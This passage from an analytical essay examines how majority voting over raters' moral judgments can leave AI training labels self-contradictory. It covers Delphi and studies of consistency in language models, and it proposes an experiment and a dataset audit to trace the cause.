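If the target is the raw votes, that row has the fewest disagreements with the raters, so training applies the distance-based rule. Training on the vote shares can have the same result, because Dietrich and List show that this row also has the smallest total gap between its answers (written as 1 or 0) and the shares. For the original panel, the rule gives a three-way tie, so details such as the random starting point could decide the verdict.

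Training on majority labels discards the size of each majority, leaving only each proposition's weight in the loss. These weights, w_A, w_B and w_C, could be the numbers of training examples on each proposition, taken from many promise cases that the model cannot tell apart.

| Permitted answers | Majority labels they get wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all three | C | w_C |
| Accept only A | B | w_B |
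| Accept only B | A | w_A |
| Accept none | A and B | w_A + w_B |

The best fit mislabels the proposition with the smallest weight. With 1,000 examples on each premise and 500 on the verdict, the model outputs "wrong". If the developer then adds 1,500 more verdicts of the same kind from another dataset, it outputs "not wrong", because a premise now has the smallest weight. The moral verdict changes because of how many examples of each type were convenient to collect, even though no rater has changed their mind.

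Training on raw votes limits this effect because large majorities count for more. In the panel of five, suppose a verdict has half the weight of a premise. The model that best fits the majority labels outputs "wrong", although four of the five raters disagree. With raw votes, the model outputs "not wrong", because the distance-based rule overrules that panel's verdict only if a verdict has less than one third the weight of a premise. A sufficiently lopsided mix of examples can still reduce the weight that far.

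Bachmann and colleagues treat selecting the training data and choosing the objective as separate points for public input. In this model the two are hard to separate, because doubling the examples on a proposition has the same effect as doubling its weight in the loss. A developer can at least set the weights explicitly rather than leave them to the mix of available data.

A model can also return a probability for each permitted row instead of choosing one. If the developer trains it on the raters' complete judgment sets with the log loss, the best fit gives each row the share of raters who hold it. For the panel of seven, this is 3/7 for the row that accepts everything and 2/7 for each of the two rows that accept only one premise. The probabilities of the separate answers are then coherent, but taking the most probable answer to each question can still produce an inconsistent set. Here it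 gives yes, yes and no, while the most probable row is yes, yes and yes.

Commonly used neural networks fall between the flexible model and the restricted one. They can give contradictory answers, but they produce all their answers with the same internal layers, so training on one question can alter the answers to another. The derivations describe the two extremes and don't determine what a particular network will do.

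### A separate prediction for each rater

Another approach is to train the model to predict each annotator's answers separately and take the vote afterward. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this in 2021 with BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. A shared network processed each text, and a separate output layer, or head, predicted each annotator's answer. Each head learned only from the texts its annotator had labelled. To classify a new text, the researchers took a majority vote among the heads.

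They first used the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 social media posts. Eighteen annotators had judged whether posts were hate speech, with about three judging each post. The researchers scored each method on how well it predicted the majority label, using F1, which has a maximum of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hate speech with the share of hate speech that the method flags.

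| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 |
| Shared network with a head for each annotator | 59.5 |

The separate models probably did worst because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a model on. The shared network avoided this problem and took about 22 minutes to train, compared with 20 for the model trained on majority labels.

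The second dataset covered six emotions in Reddit posts. The model with a head for each annotator did better than the model trained on majority labels on only two of them. After the researchers removed annotators with few labels, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. These results suggest that taking the vote last lowers accuracy only slightly at most, and sometimes improves it. The more consistent benefit was that variation among the heads tracked disagreement among annotators better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty did, except on one emotion.

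These are observations of trained models, but they don't bear directly on the discursive dilemma, because each experiment covered one yes-or-no question at a time. The result for the promise case again has to be derived. With one head per rater, the best fit reproduces all three raters' rows, and each row is consistent. A majority vote on each proposition then gives yes, yes and no. The contradiction arises only at this last step, so the developer can replace the vote with a rule that gives consistent labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues explicitly leave the final aggregation method open.

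Separate heads could also solve the problem of different panels. In the Gab experiment, all 18 heads made a prediction for every post, although only about three annotators had judged each one. If raters had answered linked questions about different cases, their heads could predict answers to all of the questions for every case. The predicted vote shares would then come from a single panel, and they would be coherent as long as each head was consistent.

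That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a head predicts each of its rater's answers correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The predicted row then breaks the linking rule about 25% of the time for a rater who accepts all three propositions, and about 17% of the time for a rater who accepts only one premise. The developer can prevent this by restricting each head to the permitted rows, but a head that makes a mistake will then predict a consistent set of opinions that its rater doesn't hold.

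More recent proposals change what the model predicts or how it combines the predictions. Conitzer and colleagues suggest predicting how different kinds of evaluators would respond, which is more practical than training a separate head for each person. But if a prediction represents the majority view of a group, the discursive dilemma can occur within that group, and its predicted judgments may already be inconsistent before any final vote. Bachmann and colleagues describe another line of research, in which developers replace the voting rule with a neural network trained on examples of people's preferences. If the learned rule decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, the impossibility theorems apply to it as much as to majority voting.

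### A moral view, a forecast or neither

A model trained on majority labels can forecast majority opinion accurately and still be incoherent as a source of moral judgments. In the original panel, most raters think the promise was binding, most think nothing excused breaking it, and most think breaking it was not wrong. These three statements are all true, so they cannot contradict one another. They become contradictory only when someone drops the words "most raters think" and treats the majority verdicts as moral claims.

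List calls the majority's opinion an "aggregate attitude", an observer's summary of what individuals think. He sees no reason to expect such summaries to be consistent, because the people in an opinion poll are not a single agent. He contrasts aggregate attitudes with the attitudes of a group that is itself an agent, such as a company. He suggests that rules which give up independence may be better seen as producing coherent corrections of the aggregate attitudes, or the attitudes a group might rationally adopt if it were such an agent.

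A flexible model trained on one panel's vote shares coherently forecasts what share of similar raters would agree with a verdict, and the developer can check the forecast by asking more of them. An interface could correctly describe the output as "about two thirds of raters would call this promise binding." A model trained on majority labels instead forecasts which side would win each vote. When the labels come from different panels, each output may still be a good forecast for its own panel, but together the outputs don't describe one population's opinions or a coherent moral view.

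If a model is restricted to consistent answers, those answers come closer to forming a moral view, because the verdicts fit the reasons. It is unclear whose view this is. With three or more premises, it may be one that no rater holds, and the developer's choice of weights may have determined it. The raters also never agreed to act as a group or to stand by the result. The answers are therefore more accurately described as the developer's moral position, with the raters' votes as evidence for it.

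If a user asks a chatbot whether breaking the promise was wrong and it answers "no", the user will normally take this as a claim about the act, not a prediction about raters. Training on majority labels then amounts to deferring to the majority on every question. List's paper on supermajority testimony begins with Pettit's argument that such deference can be reasonable about whether a car ran a red light but is not generally reasonable about whether abortion is wrong. Moral beliefs are more closely tied to a person's other beliefs, so adopting the majority's moral beliefs one at a time can produce contradictions.

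Some philosophers doubt that even individuals should be held to consistency. *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, by Briggs, Cariani and colleagues, proposes a different requirement for rational belief, which avoids the standard doctrinal paradox. Lotteries make this kind of view attractive, since it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. For a model, the view is plausible as long as nobody combines its answers. But people give reasons so that others can draw conclusions from them. A user who accepts the answers "binding" and "no excuse" will infer that breaking the promise was wrong, although the model's own verdict is that it was not wrong.

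*Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* makes the more radical proposal that a group's beliefs should depend on the reasons and evidence available to the group, not on its members' beliefs. This avoids many of the impossibility theorems. In the promise case, the model would have to judge whether there was a threat or a medical emergency, and what follows from it, instead of predicting votes. Raters could still help by pointing out considerations that the developer had missed. But someone would have to decide what counts as a reason and how strong it is, and raters disagree about that too.

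## How to test a trained model for inherited contradictions

A model that perfectly fits contradictory majority labels will reproduce the contradiction, but only an experiment can show whether real networks do so. Researchers have documented many contradictions in models' moral verdicts since 2021. The studies discussed here trace none of them to majority voting, and in the best-known case most of the training labels were not decided by vote.

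### Delphi's contradictions

Delphi, a model the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, predicts people's moral judgments of everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million examples with judgments taken unchanged from existing datasets. Delphi answered 92.8% of the examples held out from training correctly.

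Delphi also gave inconsistent answers. It rated practising drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as okay. Jiang and colleagues point out that such systems often have no mechanism to enforce consistency.

Some of Delphi's odd answers are not contradictions, because a person could consistently hold all of them. The magazine Nautilus reported that Delphi rated becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, reported that Delphi rated spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. The two answers about the cat do conflict, because the descriptions mean the same thing.

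That conflict involves only two propositions, so majority voting by one panel of consistent raters could not have produced it. A model that contradicts itself when someone rephrases a question has a different fault.

Majority voting is also unlikely to have caused most of Delphi's contradictions. About 87% of its training data, the Norm Bank, comes from Social Chemistry 101, in which most rules of thumb have annotations from only one worker. The contradictions could instead come from different workers judging related situations, or from mistakes in learning.

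### The dispute over conflicting judgments

Talat and colleagues argue that any model like Delphi will be inconsistent. A survey of moral opinion can record conflicting views, but a model's verdicts are claims about what is right, and conflicting claims can't all be correct. They argue that praising the diversity of the training judgments therefore means wanting a self-contradictory ethical model. They also reject averaging as a way to find moral truth. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight may be close to the truth, and anyone can check by weighing the ox. Morality has no such check, and the average view may be a prejudice, such as the hostility to Roma people that is common in parts of Europe.

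Jiang and colleagues reply that a procedure can start from inconsistent judgments and still end with consistent principles. Moral philosophers often work this way, using reflective equilibrium to revise intuitions and principles until they fit together.

The reply is right in principle, and the distance-based rule is a simple procedure of this kind. Talat and colleagues also treat disagreement too readily as contradiction. When raters split two to one on a single question, the resulting label contradicts nothing. But the reply doesn't work as a defense of Delphi, because Delphi's training had no step that reconciled conflicting judgments. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi doesn't resolve these conflicts in the way these philosophical methods require.

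### Adding a consistency check to Delphi

For a later version, Delphi+, Jiang and colleagues collected at least three people's answers to each of 78,131 questions from Delphi's public website, and trained on all the answers instead of only the majority's. In a test of whether the model affirmed universal human rights for 213 social groups, the error rate fell from 1.3% for Delphi to 0.7% for Delphi+. Because they both added new data and kept the disagreement in it, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. The test also doesn't measure consistency across linked questions.

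Jiang, Hwang and colleagues added an explicit consistency check to Delphi in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). Their hybrid system breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten moral rules such as "do not kill". It marks conflicting pairs of verdicts. A solver then chooses which verdicts to keep, and a majority vote among those gives the final answer. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

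The check has two limits that matter for linked questions. It looks only for conflicts between pairs, so it can't represent the contradiction in the promise case, where any two of the three labels are compatible. It also doesn't always remove the conflicts it finds. The solver gains one point for each conflicting pair it breaks up, but loses the weight of any verdict it drops. Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its paraphrases each have a weight of 3. If two of them conflict only with each other, the solver gets 6 points for keeping both and 3 + 1 = 4 for keeping one, so it keeps both. The majority vote then produces a single answer, which hides the conflict.

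### Contradiction rates in language models

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, measured contradictions in three open language models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). They wrote scenarios about conflicts between truth and consequences, fairness and efficiency, and emotion and cold reasoning. For each scenario they wrote three questions from the standpoint of one moral theory (deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics), varying the framing but not the situation. AI agents and human annotators translated the responses into logical statements, and the researchers compared the three responses in pairs.

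The share of contradictory pairs ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and scenario. Holding the theory fixed strengthens the design, because a model that switches from utilitarianism to deontology may change its verdict without making a logical mistake.

The 78% figure needs careful interpretation. If just one response in each group of three disagrees with the other two, two of the three pairs conflict, which already gives a rate of 67%. The framings also introduced slightly different moral tensions, which could justify some differences between the responses. Comparing responses in pairs would also miss a contradiction that appears only when all three are considered together. The models are small by 2026 standards, so the rates may not carry over to leading systems.

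### Building a consensus from several models

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a panel of models judged 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit. Each model scored the acceptability of each dilemma from 0 to 1 under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. A statistical procedure estimated how reliable each model was and combined the scores into one probability per dilemma and heading, giving more reliable models more influence.

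The paper aims for "coherence over correctness", but it uses "coherence" to mean agreement with the models' shared view. It reports that consensus scores for justice and virtue were closely correlated across dilemmas (0.83), and those for deontology and utilitarianism less closely (0.55). These correlations don't test whether the answers about any one dilemma obey a linking rule. The questions also have no strict link, since an act can be acceptable to a utilitarian but not to a deontologist.

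If a developer used the same method on the promise case, the contradiction could return. Suppose three models answer as the three raters do, are equally reliable, and recognise "yes" and "no" cases equally well. If the procedure also starts with no lean towards either answer, it gives "binding", "no excuse" and "not wrong". The paper shows that the method's consensus barely changes when a model that answers at random joins the panel, but the contradiction in the promise case doesn't depend on random answers.

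Debate is an alternative to voting. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five language models vote on 1,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars and then argue for up to five rounds. The models were unanimous in 36% of the dilemmas before debating and in 95% afterwards. But their choices moved away from those of human participants in an earlier study. The average difference between models and humans in how much each feature of a dilemma affected the choice grew from 0.209 to 0.315. The models converged on simple rules such as always saving humans over animals, a preference most people hold less absolutely.

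Neither unanimity nor closeness to human choices tests consistency across linked questions. A unanimous panel gives consistent labels if each member's answers are consistent, but debating the questions separately could make a member's answers contradict each other. For example, other models might persuade a member to accept A in one debate and reject C in another.

### Other causes of the same symptom

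A model that outputs "binding", "no excuse" and "not wrong" may have learned this combination from majority labels, but several other faults can produce it.

Nokhiz and colleagues cite research in which language models contradicted themselves on rephrased factual questions and failed to tell a statement from its negation. These failures can occur without moral disagreement or a vote.

**Random sampling.** Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random. Suppose a model has learned the original panel's vote shares exactly, and so answers "yes" to A, B and C with probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. If a tester asks each question in a separate conversation, the answers break the linking rule 48% of the time. The rate can be higher even when the majority labels are consistent. If 60% of raters accept all three propositions and 40% reject all three, answers sampled separately from the vote shares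 break the rule 53% of the time.

Asking repeatedly and keeping the most common answer may not solve this, because that is also a majority vote. A chatbot might adopt one of the three original raters' views at random in each conversation and answer consistently throughout. The most common answers across many conversations would still be yes, yes and no. The tester's vote would have created the discursive dilemma, so the tester also needs to count how often the answers within a single conversation are consistent.

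**Missing context.** A model may fill the gaps in a short description differently for each question. It might treat a promise as binding because the text mentions no threat, then excuse breaking it because such promises often involve an emergency. People also respond to context, as Talat and colleagues note, citing an experiment in which participants resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in text.

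**Inconsistent raters.** If most raters themselves answer yes, yes and no, the majority labels accurately record their mistake or their rejection of the linking rule. Using a separate panel for each question can also produce contradictory labels, even if every rater is consistent.

In the promise case, an odd-sized panel of consistent raters can break the rule only by accepting both premises and rejecting C, so a model that often accepts C while rejecting a premise has some other problem.

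Yes-yes-no answers alone are weak evidence that a model inherited the contradiction, however, because random mistakes also produce that row more often than any other rule-breaking row. If a model starts from each of the four permitted rows equally often and gets one answer wrong at random, 3/8 of the resulting rule-breaking rows are yes-yes-no. To identify the cause, a researcher has to change the training labels and see whether the model's answers change too.

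### An experiment that separates the causes

The experiment trains otherwise identical models on different summaries of the same raters' answers.

1. **Write linked sets.** Each set contains a case, its premises and its conclusion. Include some "or" rules and some comparisons, so that the result doesn't depend on one type of link. Add control sets in which every possible contradiction involves only two propositions, since voting by one consistent panel can't make those contradictory.
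2. **Collect complete answers.** The same raters answer every question in a set, and also say whether they accept the linking rule. Keep only complete and consistent judgment sets, and replace the discarded ones so that every panel has the same odd number of raters. Record how many were discarded and why, because filtering may remove people with a particular moral view.
3. **Make four sets of training targets.** These are the majority labels, the vote shares, the labels from a distance-based rule with a fixed way of breaking ties, and one rater's answers. The last requires a few raters who judge every case. Train a separate model for each of them, so that the result doesn't rest on one person's views.
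4. **Match the models.** Start from the same pretrained model, and use the same texts, loss function and amount of training. Repeat each run with several random seeds. Test the pretrained model as well, since it may contradict itself before any of this training.
5. **Hold out whole cases.** If a case's premises are in the training data and its conclusion is in the test, the model has already seen part of the set. Have separate panels judge the held-out cases, so that the researcher knows which ones have contradictory majorities.
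6. **Control the wording.** Put each test question in five wordings that independent readers agree mean the same. Use the model's most probable answer, not a random sample. Count a contradiction as stable only if each answer stays the same in all five wordings, and report separately how often answers change.

The choice of cases largely determines whether the experiment can detect an effect. In the promise case, the distance-based rule changes one of the three labels when the majorities conflict and none when they don't. If one case in ten has contradictory majorities, the majority labels and the distance-based labels differ on only about 3% of the training answers, so noise could easily hide a real effect.

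A researcher can use a first panel to find contested cases and include more of them in the training set. If half the training cases have contradictory majorities, the two sets of labels differ on about 17% of answers. A second panel should supply the labels, because some cases will have looked contradictory in the first panel only by chance. Every model must train on the same mix of cases.

The test set needs enough contested cases too. If one model gives contradictory verdicts on 30% of them and another on 10%, about 60 cases per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Distinguishing 15% from 10% would take nearly 700 cases per model. These figures assume the models' results are independent samples. Testing every model on the same cases usually reduces the number needed.

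The researcher can reuse the same answers for two more training runs. One uses majority labels that include the discarded judgment sets, to measure how much inconsistent raters contribute to the contradictions. The other uses majority votes from a different group of raters for each question, to imitate a dataset labeled by separate panels. To examine the effect of missing context, the researcher can add details to some test cases, such as whether there was a threat. Raters must judge these new versions too, because the details may also settle their disagreement.

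### What the results would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The majority-label models give many more stable yes-yes-no answers than the distance-based and one-rater models, mainly where held-out majorities conflict | The models learned the contradiction from the majority labels |
| The vote-share models' outputs obey the laws of probability but contradict each other after a cutoff at one half | The cutoff creates the contradiction |
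| The distance-based models contradict themselves often, but the one-rater models don't | The models blend labels that are consistent within each case but differ between similar cases |
| All the models, including the pretrained one, contradict themselves about equally often | Voting is not the main cause |
| Answers often change between wordings, and few contradictions are stable | The models are sensitive to wording |
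| The models often accept C while rejecting a premise | The models make separate mistakes on each question, or don't follow the linking rule |
| No model contradicts itself, even where held-out majorities conflict | Training on one question keeps the answers to the others in line, despite the labels |

The third result is possible because consistent labels don't guarantee consistent answers. Suppose a model can't distinguish between three cases, and the distance-based rule gives them three consistent sets of labels: "accept all three", "accept only A" and "accept only B". Under the log loss, the model's best outputs for A, B and C are the averages of these labels, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. A cutoff turns these into the inconsistent answers yes, yes and no, so the model has in effect taken a vote among the cases. One rater's verdicts may be easier to predict from the text, which would leave the model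 with less to average.

If the majority-label models contradict themselves more often, a developer has good reason to change the voting rule. If they don't, a new rule could still make the dataset more coherent, but it would probably do little for the model's consistency.

This experiment requires control over the training data. Someone testing a finished chatbot can count its contradictions but can't determine from its answers alone whether majority labels caused them. Developers could run the experiment on a smaller model, though the results may not hold for a larger one.

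### Auditing an existing dataset

A developer who already has a dataset can check for contradictions without training anything. The audit needs the following records:

- each rater's verdict on each proposition, with a code that identifies the rater but not their name;
- a code for each case, and the exact wording of the questions and instructions;
- the linking rule, and whether the rater saw and accepted it;
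- blank answers, stored separately from "no";
- answers that the developer removed, with the reason;
- the voting rule, any weights, and how it breaks ties.

The auditor first finds the linked groups and counts how many have a full set of answers from the same raters. For those groups, the useful counts are:

1. how many raters broke the linking rule;
2. how many majority sets break it, both with all raters and with only the consistent ones, reported by panel size;
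3. how many verdicts change under a premise-based, conclusion-based or distance-based rule.

If different raters answered different questions, the auditor can still count contradictory labels but should report them separately, because splitting the raters into panels may have caused the contradictions.

How much an audit can establish depends on what the developer kept.

| Surviving records | What an auditor can find | What the records no longer show |
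|---|---|---|
| Each rater's verdicts | All three counts | Views on questions nobody asked |
| Vote totals for each proposition | Contradictory majorities, and the labels under the three other rules | Whether each rater was consistent |
| Majority labels only | Contradictory labels | The size of each majority, and whether voting or the raters caused the contradiction |
| Labels on conclusions only | Conflicts between conclusions, if they are linked | Whether the verdicts fit the majority's reasons |

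Even exact vote totals can be insufficient to identify the cause of a contradiction. In the original panel, three consistent raters give A two votes, B two and C one. Three other raters could produce the same totals by answering yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-no, although the first two break the linking rule. If the auditor assumes that every rater was consistent, the totals in the promise case determine how many raters held each judgment set. With three premises, they generally don't, even under that assumption, because the premises' supporters can overlap in different ways and still produce the same totals.

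Combining datasets can make the original records harder to obtain. Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that they had no direct access to the annotators behind the datasets in the Norm Bank. Developers in this position can ask the original researchers for the individual verdicts, or have a new panel answer complete linked sets for a random sample of cases. The new answers would show how often the new panel's majority verdicts conflict, but not whether the original raters were consistent.
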